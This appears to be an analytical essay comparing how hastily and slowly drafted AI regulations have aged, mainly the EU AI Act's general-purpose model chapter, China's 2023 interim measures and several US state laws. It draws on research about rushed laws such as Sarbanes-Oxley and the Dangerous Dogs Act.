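# Did AI rules written in haste after ChatGPT age worse than slower ones?

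## What counts as a hasty rule, and when has a rule aged badly?

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence (AI) company, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that let anyone get an essay, an answer or computer code by typing a request in ordinary language. Governments reacted at different speeds. Chinese regulators issued binding rules for such services in July 2023. Members of the European Parliament added duties for the makers of the underlying models to a two-year-old bill, and several US states passed AI laws within one short legislative session. Elsewhere legislators waited for expert reports, or let one bill fail and tried again with another. Four years later the quick rules and the slow ones all have a record, so we can ask whether haste did any harm.

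Political attention to AI has jumped. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, counted 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings of the US Congress in 2022 and 131 in 2023. State legislatures passed fewer than 10 AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, counting only laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence".

The European Union (EU) already had a draft AI law when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 after three years of expert advice, and Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, had called it "future-proof". But the draft did not mention the type of AI that powers ChatGPT, the Deccan Herald recounted in December 2023. Dragos Tudorache, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the bill, told the Associated Press, in a story The Christian Science Monitor ran as *Europe's first AI rules*,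 that the chatbot had ended any doubt about whether the law needed to deal with such systems.

### General-purpose models and training compute

Most of the AI that lawmakers had in mind before 2022 did one job, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or matching faces. The Commission's draft therefore based the strictness of its rules on a system's intended purpose. The strictest rules short of a ban applied to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in a listed sensitive field such as hiring or credit, or as a safety component of a regulated product. While the bill was still under negotiation, the think tank Bruegel explained that this approach suited the new models badly because European product law is designed for products with a single, well-defined purpose. A customer can adapt one of these models to many uses, each with its own risks.

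The final AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" where earlier drafts said "foundation models". Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *General-purpose AI models* that, to meet the legal definition, a model must show "significant generality", be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be something other companies can build into their own products. The definition excludes models that exist only for research or prototyping before release.

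That definition leaves a lot to judgement, so the EU added numerical thresholds. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and gradually adjusting its internal values, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission explains that it normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much compute.

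The AI Act's second threshold is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Above it, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, the label for the most capable models, and the provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it. Training compute is a practical measure for regulators because the developer can count it before anyone has tested what the model can do. But it is only a proxy for capability, and better methods can produce the same capability with less compute.

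### How the rules come about

An EU regulation directly binds people and companies in all 27 member states. The Commission drafts it, usually with an impact assessment, which is a study of the likely costs and benefits. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend the draft separately and have to agree on one text. They mostly do so in trilogues, which are closed negotiations among the three institutions. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) counted 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term. In that term, 86% of proposals passed at first reading, the earliest stage at which Parliament and Council can agree. In separate figures from the Research Service (2024), a first-reading law took 17 months on average and a law that needed a second reading took 39. The growing use of an urgent procedure helps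 explain why Parliament and Council closed 118 of 415 files without any trilogue, up from 28 of 401 in the previous term.

After a regulation is adopted, European standards bodies write harmonised standards, technical documents that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. Providers of general-purpose models can also use a voluntary code of practice to show how they meet their duties. A regulation can therefore become law years before companies know exactly how to comply.

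China's rules for generative AI are departmental rules, which ministries and other central agencies issue. They rank below statutes, which the national legislature passes, and administrative regulations, which the premier signs. An agency puts the rule in its yearly plan, drafts it, sends it through legal review and decides on it at a meeting of its leadership. The State Council's *国务院关于修改〈规章制定程序条例〉的决定* (2017), which amended these procedures, requires the drafting agency to publish the draft for comment, normally for at least 30 days, unless the matter is secret. When a subject falls under several departments, they must issue the rule jointly, and a rule from one of them alone is invalid. A department also may not add to citizens' duties without a basis in a higher law or a State Council decision.

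China's rulemaking procedures lack some requirements that a European or American lawyer would expect. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law, noted in The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018) that agencies do not have to publish an analysis of a rule's effects or explain what they did with the public's comments. The Communist Party has a formal role in approving important rules. With no parliament to persuade, an agency that has the agreement of the other agencies involved can go from draft to binding rule in a few months without breaking any procedural requirement.

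In a US state, a legislator introduces a bill, committees hold hearings and may rewrite it, both chambers pass the same text (Nebraska has only one), and the governor signs or vetoes it. Time is the main constraint. Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions* lists 45 calendar days a year for Utah's legislature and 120 for Colorado's. Tennessee allows 90 legislative days, and Texas holds a 140-day regular session only in odd-numbered years. Only nine states have full-time legislators. One is California, whose 2026 session ran from early January to the end of August. Few states require anything like the Commission's impact assessment before a vote.

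### Signs of haste

No single deadline can separate hasty rules from careful ones, so it makes sense to compare each rule with the normal pace for its kind. Three months would be very fast for an EU regulation, but it is twice the length of a Utah legislative session.

The easiest sign of haste to measure is drafting time, the time from a rule's first public text to its adoption, though the adoption date can be ambiguous. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 11 April 2023. According to the notice that opens the final text, the agency adopted the measures at a meeting on 23 May, but it and six other departments issued them only on 10 July. The July date is the better one because a joint rule needs all its signatories, so the drafting time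 was 90 days.

Another sign of haste is late insertion. Lawmakers sometimes add a new subject to a bill that is already well advanced, and the new part then moves as fast as the rest without having gone through the same early stages. They can also skip steps altogether, such as an impact assessment, a public consultation or an expert report. A missing step suggests haste only where that step is the norm. A Chinese agency that publishes no impact analysis has not skipped a step, because nobody required one, although the rule may be worse without it.

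The AI Act shows why the time taken has to be counted for each provision rather than for the whole law. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021 and the Act was published in July 2024, 39 months later, which is more than double the EU average of 17 months for a first-reading law. A group of 52 experts, a report with 33 recommendations and nearly 50 hearings and meetings in one parliamentary committee preceded the proposal. By that measure the AI Act is among the most deliberate AI laws anywhere. But Euronews (2023) reported on 11 May 2023 that two parliamentary committees had just voted to add duties for foundation models to the Commission's text. The negotiators reached a political deal seven months after that vote, in December 2023, and the Act was published 14 months after it. If we count instead from the Council's agreement to cover general-purpose AI, at about the time ChatGPT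 appeared, publication took some 19 months. Neither 14 nor 19 months is extreme next to the EU average. The duties count as hasty mostly because they were added late to a law whose preparatory studies had concentrated on something else.

Drafting time can also mislead about how much deliberation a rule received. A bill may sit in committee for a year without anyone deliberating on it, and a quick rule may build on slower work. For example, the Interim Measures send some providers to a filing system that China had already set up for recommendation algorithms, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

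### Four tests of ageing

The simplest test is survival, which a rule passes if it is still in force in December 2026. A rule can fail because a legislature repeals or replaces it, a court strikes it down, or it expires under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Federal law can also override a US state law, which is called pre-emption.

To judge a rule by its amendments, we look at what lawmakers later changed, and above all whether they changed the substance or only the dates. One revision can do both. The EU's first revision of the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI of 8 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It also prohibited AI practices that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay left the high-risk duties in place, while the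 prohibition added a new rule.

The application test is whether a rule took effect on schedule and whether an authority has enforced it since. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a provider for breaking them until a year later. Many of the rules are so new that there is little evidence yet about enforcement.

Fit is whether a rule covers the systems that came after it. The standard case of failure is the Commission's 2021 draft, which failed before it became law. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the Commission, sent 20 pages of comments on a draft and warned that anything outside its list of high-risk uses would not count. Judging fit takes more than reading definitions, because a rule may explicitly cover a new kind of system while its duties miss whatever is dangerous about that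 system.

The tests can give conflicting results, and the conflict is often informative. For example, a rule that nobody enforces survives easily because nobody has a reason to attack it.

Amendment is the test most open to misreading, because people tend to treat a quick amendment as an admission that the original rule was bad. Sometimes it is. The AI Act's timetable for high-risk systems depended on harmonised standards that did not yet exist, which was a fairly ordinary planning error. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August, and that legislators cited the missing standards when they moved the dates.

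Other rules are built to change. Article 51 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this by delegated act, which lets it change technical details without a new law. If it raised the threshold, the provision would be working as intended, but it would be worrying if the threshold stayed the same while the technology moved past it. The Chinese measures also have "interim" in their title, which signals a later revision.

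Some rules also change for political reasons that have little to do with how they were drafted. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, soon after taking office, and not because of a defect in its wording. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and tied some federal funding to whether states avoid conflicting AI laws. A state that softens its law under that pressure may be softening a good one. For each amendment, then, one needs to know which provision changed, what reason the legislators gave, and whether a carefully drafted rule in its place would also have been changed.

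### The rules compared

The table sorts the main rules by these signs of haste. It splits the EU's single law in two. In the state rows, "slow" means only that the text received more work than one short session allows. California's AI Transparency Act had most of a full-year session, the Texas law began as a much wider proposal that legislators cut back, and California's SB 53 followed an expert report that the governor had commissioned. The table includes South Korea's law as a slow national statute from outside the EU.

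| Jurisdiction | Rule | Fast or slow |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, chapter on general-purpose AI models | Fast |
| EU | AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Slow |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Fast |
| Colorado | Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 24-205 (2024) | Fast |
| Utah | Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, SB 149 (2024) | Fast |
| Tennessee | ELVIS Act, on AI imitations of a person's voice (2024) | Fast |
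| California | AI Transparency Act, SB 942 (2024) | Slow |
| California | SB 53, on the largest AI developers (2025) | Slow |
| Texas | Responsible AI Governance Act, HB 149 (2025) | Slow |
| South Korea | Framework Act on AI | Slow |

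## Have laws written quickly in other fields aged worse?

Scholars have argued for decades over the results of hastily written laws, mostly in United States financial regulation. Their work gives a rough idea of what to expect from quick AI rules. The evidence that hasty laws age worse is thinner than their bad reputation suggests, and some evidence points the other way.

### Collingridge's dilemma

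David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology has few users and little money behind it, so a government can still change its course easily, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge as saying, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time experience reveals the harm, change has become expensive and slow. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, people and institutions have by then adjusted their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct effective control.

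The dilemma leaves open whether a government should act early or wait. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it would do little damage in the meantime. He was writing about choices of technology, but the same standard works for laws. A hasty rule is much less risky if a regulator can fix it in a month than if repealing it takes a decade.

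### Sarbanes-Oxley and the "iron law"

Roberta Romano, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that the laws Congress passes in a crisis are very hard to correct. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The House passed a bill in April 2002. The Senate passed its version unanimously, but only in July, after the WorldCom scandal broke and four months before the midterm elections. President Bush signed the Act on 30 July.

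Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examined four of the act's requirements. Companies had to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors and have executives certify the financial statements. They could no longer buy certain consulting services from their auditors or lend money to their own executives. Romano found that reformers had wanted independent directors and a split between auditing and consulting for years, and that Congress had considered the split in the 1970s. Enron's collapse gave them a chance to get these proposals passed, whether or not the proposals addressed why the company failed. Both chambers' bills had only required companies to disclose loans to executives, until two senators proposed a ban on the Senate floor and the Senate adopted it without debate.

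Romano then compared the four requirements with existing research in accounting and finance, and concluded that they would do little for investors. No state had made any of these practices compulsory in its own company law. Her strongest argument against haste is that the research was already available while Congress was drafting, so Congress needed only enough time to read it.

She later generalised the argument into an "iron law" of financial regulation, which *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets out in four steps. Major US financial laws come out of crises, when little is known about what went wrong. Congress therefore adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. Flaws are inevitable because financial markets are so uncertain, and the flaws persist because the checks and balances of the US system make any statute hard to revise or repeal.

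*Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (Romano, 2014) gives two examples of how long Congress can take to revise a law. Fairly small changes to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 took 11 years. Exempting even the smallest firms from Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement that an auditor vouch for a company's internal financial controls took eight. Large banks that have already paid to comply with a law also have less reason to lobby for its repeal, and the chief executive of Goldman Sachs once described regulation as a bit of a moat that kept new competitors out.

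If Romano is right, a hasty law's survival is weak evidence that it was good, because bad ones last too. We should then expect quickly written AI statutes to stay in force while fitting the technology increasingly poorly. A quick rule that lawmakers soon replaced might even count as a success.

But some of Romano's own examples make haste look less important. The securities laws of the 1930s followed several years of Senate hearings, and she thinks Congress aimed those badly too. Bank regulators worked from 1998 to 2004 on the second version of the Basel accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. They had technical expertise and little press attention, yet Romano argues that the accords encouraged banks to pile up mortgage assets and so contributed to the financial crisis. The US securities regulator's rule on shareholder nominations for company boards took more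 than a decade to produce, but a federal appeals court struck it down because the agency had not analysed the costs and benefits properly. Romano accepts that even well-informed rules are prone to error in an industry that changes as fast as finance. The same could easily be true of AI, in which case extra drafting time would help less than one might hope.

### The replies to Romano

John Coates of Harvard Law School thought the critics had the Act's purpose wrong. *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Coates, 2007) argues that its main goal was to fix auditing, which was widely agreed to be working poorly, and that its most important part was a new body to oversee auditors. Romano's four requirements do not include that body. Coates conceded that regulators had applied the rules on internal controls too aggressively, but the costs were already falling, and he expected investors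 to gain from fewer frauds and more reliable accounts. He wanted Congress to leave the Act in place and regulators to apply it better.

Others defended the Act's results. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, agreed that the Act was unevenly drafted and that Congress had not vetted it in the usual way, but judged that it seemed to have improved how companies run themselves. Robert Prentice and David Spence went further in a 2007 reply in the Georgetown Law Journal. They disputed that Congress had done substantial harm by legislating in haste, and argued that the research supported the four requirements better than Romano had said.

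Both sides had evidence. Romano could cite studies of lower profits, less corporate risk-taking and a more expensive market for directors, as well as foreign companies considering leaving US stock exchanges. The defenders could point to better financial reporting, but the Act coincided with the scandals, a recession and auditors becoming more cautious, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the Act caused.

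Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which is probably the most closely studied hasty law. Despite severe criticism, the Act and the institutions it created had survived almost intact. In surveys, well-informed people said it had improved financial reporting. The direct costs were large and fell hardest on small companies, though they declined over time. Coates and Srinivasan found the research inconclusive on whether the Act had made society better off overall. AI rules have had only a fraction of that time and attention, so any claim in 2026 that a quick AI law has failed or succeeded on costs and benefits is almost certainly premature.

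### Do quick laws get amended more often?

To learn whether haste matters in general, researchers need many laws, a record of what happened to each, and a measure of how quickly each passed. Even the record is hard to assemble. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, no government publication lists the major laws Congress has repealed, so two political scientists had to reconstruct the list for 1877 to 2012, partly from old newspapers.

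Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested part of her theory on 25 important US banking laws from 1927 to 2010. She classed ten as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during a banking crisis or within two years of its end. The odds of Congress passing an important banking law were nearly four times as high in those years as in others. The crisis laws contained more regulation, and agencies issued more rules after them, although the effect was much weaker for one of the three crises. These findings concern the quantity of regulation, and Romano points out that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy. She also measured how close a law was to a crisis rather than how long the bill took. Sarbanes-Oxley is not in the sample because it covers all kinds of public companies.

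*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, 2008) examines why later Congresses soon amend some significant US laws, across all fields, and leave others as passed. Maltzman and Shipan found that a law is more likely to be changed if different parties controlled the White House and Congress when it passed, or if the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself also matter. Speed of passage is not among the predictors they highlight. Their results also count a little against the idea that more bargaining makes a law last longer, since laws passed by diverse coalitions lasted less well than those passed by strong, unified ones.

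Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, measured the speed of lawmaking in four European countries. They collected more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012. For each law, they recorded how many days it spent in parliament, whether the government had published an impact assessment, and every later amendment up to the end of 2012. They then used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered a law's monthly risk of being amended for the first time.

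Laws that spent longer in parliament were slightly more likely to be amended. Doubling the number of days was associated with about a 7% higher risk of amendment, after adjusting for the law's length, the economy and changes of government. The link is weak, and for repeated amendments it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brenner and Fazekas had recognized beforehand that it could go either way, because a long passage may mean that more people examined the bill, or that the parties were fighting over it and the losers would amend it once they could.

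Impact assessments were much more clearly associated with later amendment. Laws with an assessment had a 32% to 42% lower risk of a first amendment than laws without one, depending on which other factors the model included. The gap was widest when power had shifted between parties. This does not prove that the assessments made the laws better, since governments may write them mainly for technical bills that few people want to change. The study also counts a two-page assessment the same as a thorough one. Still, it suggests that a skipped assessment is a better warning sign than a short timetable. This is relevant to the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added to the AI Act after its preparatory studies were finished.

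In the same data, the risk of a first amendment in all four countries was highest in the first 20 to 30 months after publication and then fell steeply. The EU first amended the AI Act 24 months after publishing it, so the timing was ordinary. To judge how well the Act has aged, we have to look at what the EU changed and why.

None of these studies measures how long a single provision took to draft, which is what matters for the AI cases. Brenner and Fazekas time the whole law, starting when the bill reaches parliament, so a provision added late to a slow bill counts as slow.

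### The Dangerous Dogs Act

British lawyers and politicians usually cite the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 as their example of a bad hasty law. In May of that year a pit bull terrier mauled a six-year-old girl in Bradford, and newspapers demanded action. The House of Commons took the bill through all its stages in one day in June, and it became law in July. The Act made it an offence to keep a pit bull or any of three other types of fighting dog without an exemption. If the owner of a banned dog broke the rules, courts had to order the dog destroyed. Because the ban covered "types" and not registered breeds, owners and police spent years in court arguing over whether a dog looked enough like a pit bull.

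Christopher Hood, Robert Baldwin and Henry Rothstein used the Act in a 2000 article in the journal *Public Law* to ask when a regulatory law has failed, which is a harder question than the Act's reputation suggests. Its record on the four tests from the previous section is mixed. It is still in force after 35 years, and the police have enforced it throughout. But Parliament had to make an important change of substance in 1997, when it gave courts discretion to spare dogs that posed no danger. The Act has also fitted the problem poorly, because its list of four types did nothing about the many bites from other dogs. Ministers' power to add types to the list has proved very durable, and they used it in 2023 to ban the XL Bully, a kind of dog barely known in Britain in 1991.

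The Act's fame weakens the argument about haste, because people are more likely to remember rushed laws that went wrong than ones that worked. *Rushing to pass new laws without proper scrutiny would repeat past mistakes*, from the British think tank IPPR, reports that major laws of the 2019 to 2024 parliament, including the Illegal Migration Act 2023, were often rushed, badly drafted and followed by U-turns. The list of failures is fair, but it doesn't show how often slower laws fail.

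### Sunset clauses

In the 2014 article, Romano proposes that a crisis law should expire after about five or six years unless Congress re-enacts it. By then, people should understand the crisis better and have seen what the law does. Under this sunset clause, a bad law would lapse if legislators could not agree, whereas normally it would stay in force. She would also give regulators the power to grant exemptions and run small-scale experiments.

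The House of Lords Constitution Committee reached a similar view in its 2009 report on fast-track legislation, meaning bills that the government hurries through Parliament. It recommended that ministers explain publicly why a bill needed the fast track, and that such bills carry a sunset clause, or expiry date, by default. Parliament had used one the year before, when it took three days in February 2008 to pass a law letting the government nationalise the failing bank Northern Rock. The main powers lasted only a year, and Parliament used that year to write a permanent system for failing banks, the Banking Act 2009. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) contrasts Sarbanes-Oxley with the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act forced Congress to revisit them.

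Prentice and Spence objected that Romano had no empirical evidence that such reviews do more good than harm. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, found it ironic that she had attacked Congress for the same fault. Romano answered by pointing to the US states, where 35 legislatures passed laws in the late 1970s that made agencies justify their existence at regular intervals. Studies from the period found the reviews successful on balance, although the studies were mostly qualitative and no major agency closed. Many states later lost enthusiasm because the reviews took so much time and money.

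Coffee's other objection, that the industry may capture the review, seems to me the more serious one. By the time a law comes up for renewal, the public has moved on, but the companies it regulates still care about it. Congress routinely extends the many US tax provisions that have expiry dates, so a date alone does not guarantee a real review. Among the AI laws, Utah's has a sunset clause, but China's Interim Measures, despite their name, have no expiry date.

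### The 2025 argument over evidence

AI researchers had a similar dispute in 2025. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and many co-authors argued in the *Science* paper *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They wanted governments to protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and to encourage companies to test models before release and publish more about their safety practices.

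In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agreed that evidence is indispensable, but warned that if regulators must meet too high a standard of proof before acting, they will systematically neglect some risks. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research as a way to delay regulation. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because scientists already had strong evidence about smoking by the mid-1960s, while many of the feared harms from AI have not happened yet. But it shows that waiting can also do harm, and that the companies a rule would cover often ask for the delay.

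The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for regulation that would help governments identify and study risks, and several overlap with what Bommasani's group wants. The two groups mainly disagree about what to do about a serious risk while the evidence is still poor. Both can support an early rule that makes developers document their models and report what goes wrong. Such a rule also does fairly well by Collingridge's standard. If lawmakers ask for the wrong documents, companies waste some staff time, and lawmakers can ask for better ones in the next version.

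## How were the EU's rules for foundation models written, and have they lasted?

The EU's chapter on general-purpose AI models mostly requires things that both sides of the 2025 argument over evidence could support. It is the clearest case of a late addition among the main AI rules, because negotiators settled most of its wording in 2023. It has lasted well so far, and the EU did not change its duties when it first revised the AI Act in 2026. But the Commission has had the power to enforce it for only four months, so the chapter has not been tested much yet.

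### From an exemption to a chapter

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Slovenia was chairing the Council and proposed the first EU text to mention general-purpose AI. It gave companies no duties under the Act merely for putting a general-purpose system on the market, but anyone who put the system to a high-risk use would have to follow the rules. France took the chair in January 2022 and reversed this in its May 2022 draft, which required developers of general-purpose systems to meet many of the high-risk requirements themselves if customers might use the systems in high-risk fields.

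The Czech presidency, which came next, kept the French principle but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. Under the Council's position of 6 December 2022, the Commission would do this through an implementing act, a measure that spells out how to apply an EU law, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. Ministers adopted this position six days after the launch of ChatGPT, but their ambassadors in Brussels had settled the text on 18 November, 12 days before it.

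ChatGPT did change the Parliament's position. On 14 June 2023 the full Parliament adopted its version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A new Article 28b covered "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had coined in 2021 for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The article gave developers duties that applied to small start-ups and OpenAI alike, however customers used the model. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, bring in independent experts to help evaluate the model, limit its energy use and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

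In November 2023, a few weeks before the last round of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, which both hoped to compete with OpenAI, had lobbied against the rules.

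The deal of 8 December 2023 was a compromise. It placed a short list of binding duties on all developers and further duties on those whose models carried systemic risk. The three governments got their code of practice, which would supply the detail, but with legal duties and fines behind it. The public could not read the full agreed text until a journalist leaked it in January 2024. Parliament approved it seven weeks later, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July.

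### How much of it came after ChatGPT?

The European Parliamentary Research Service credits both the Council and the Parliament with adding the chapter, though it is often described as a response to ChatGPT. Some parts of the chapter took longer to draft than others.

| Part of the chapter | First public text | Time to publication in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI as a separate subject | Council draft, November 2021 | 31 months |
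| Duties for developers of general-purpose systems | Council draft, May 2022 | 26 months |
| Separate duties for model developers, including a training-data summary | Parliament committee text, May 2023 | 14 months |
| Systemic-risk tier and code of practice, as adopted | Leaked deal, January 2024 | Under 6 months |

The EU wrote these rules after ChatGPT, but governments had been arguing about the subject for a year by then. Little of the Council's text survived except the term "general-purpose" and the idea of leaving the detail to a later document, which became the code of practice. The detailed impact assessment was dropped, and nobody produced one before the final votes.

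The most demanding duties were also public for the shortest time. Going by Brenner and Fazekas' findings on missing impact assessments, the model chapter should have been among the parts of the Act most likely to need fixing early.

### What the chapter requires

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model, and show the documents on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must also tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. EU copyright law lets authors and publishers opt out of having their work copied for data mining, so the company must have a policy for respecting those opt-outs, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model carries systemic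 risk.

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, report incidents and keep them secure. Providers must also notify the European Commission of each model and assess and reduce its risks, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the chapter. Article 55 states the main duties in one short paragraph. That paragraph requires companies to test in line with the state of the art and report incidents "without undue delay", but it does not specify which tests count, how much remaining risk is acceptable or how many days a company has to report.

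Most of those answers are in the code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. From September 2024, nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups commented on successive drafts. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the Commission published it on 10 July. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models.

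The code sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay." A signatory has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It must also write a safety framework that sets out in advance what level of risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise that the web crawlers they use will obey sites' machine-readable instructions and will not get around paywalls.

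The code also covers companies' internal organisation. Under Commitment 8, a company must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the management works. It must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job.

The Commission added guidelines on 18 July 2025 to explain who counts as a provider. A business that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used in the original training. On 24 July the Commission released a form for the training-data summary, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes template for suppliers of general AI models*. Companies have to list the main data collections they used, according to *Commission presents template for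 General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The duty to publish the summary began nine days after the form appeared.

Most of the large developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta has the same legal duties as the others, but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

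### Survival, dates and the Digital Omnibus

The chapter began to apply on schedule in August 2025. In July, more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, had asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years, partly because the code was late. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying only the high-risk rules.

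The rules took effect on time, but the start was gentle. According to guidelines reproduced by EUbusiness, models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission had promised to spend the first year, before it could issue fines, helping companies, especially those that had signed the code. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the AI Office, recalls the supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

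The Commission also had little leverage that year. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 and restricted access because of the model's hacking ability, the Commission had no power to demand access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman who said the Commission would get access to Mythos, "if needed", once its powers began in August. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to its own new model.

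The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 was the first chance for the Parliament and the Council to correct the chapter, and they made two small changes. One removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code of practice by implementing act and so give it general validity across the EU. The reason given was that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give signatories a presumption that they comply with the law. Companies can still rely on the code because the Commission assessed it as adequate in August 2025. The change closes off one way of making the code more binding, but it does not reduce the chapter's duties.

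The other change strengthened the AI Office. It already supervised AI systems, such as chatbots, if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath. The Omnibus extended this to cases where different companies in the same corporate group developed them, so a firm can no longer put its chatbot under a national regulator by having a sister company develop it. The AI Office's control is exclusive, except in fields that have their own supervisor. Its control also covers AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

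Judged by whether its rules survived and how much they were amended, the chapter has done better than its drafting would suggest. All its duties are still in force, and legislators changed neither their substance nor their dates in the law that postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Enforcement so far

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The procedure for testing models and for cases that may end in a fine came slightly late, in a separate regulation that took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

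The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitored how models were used after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. Not every provider received the questions, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months.

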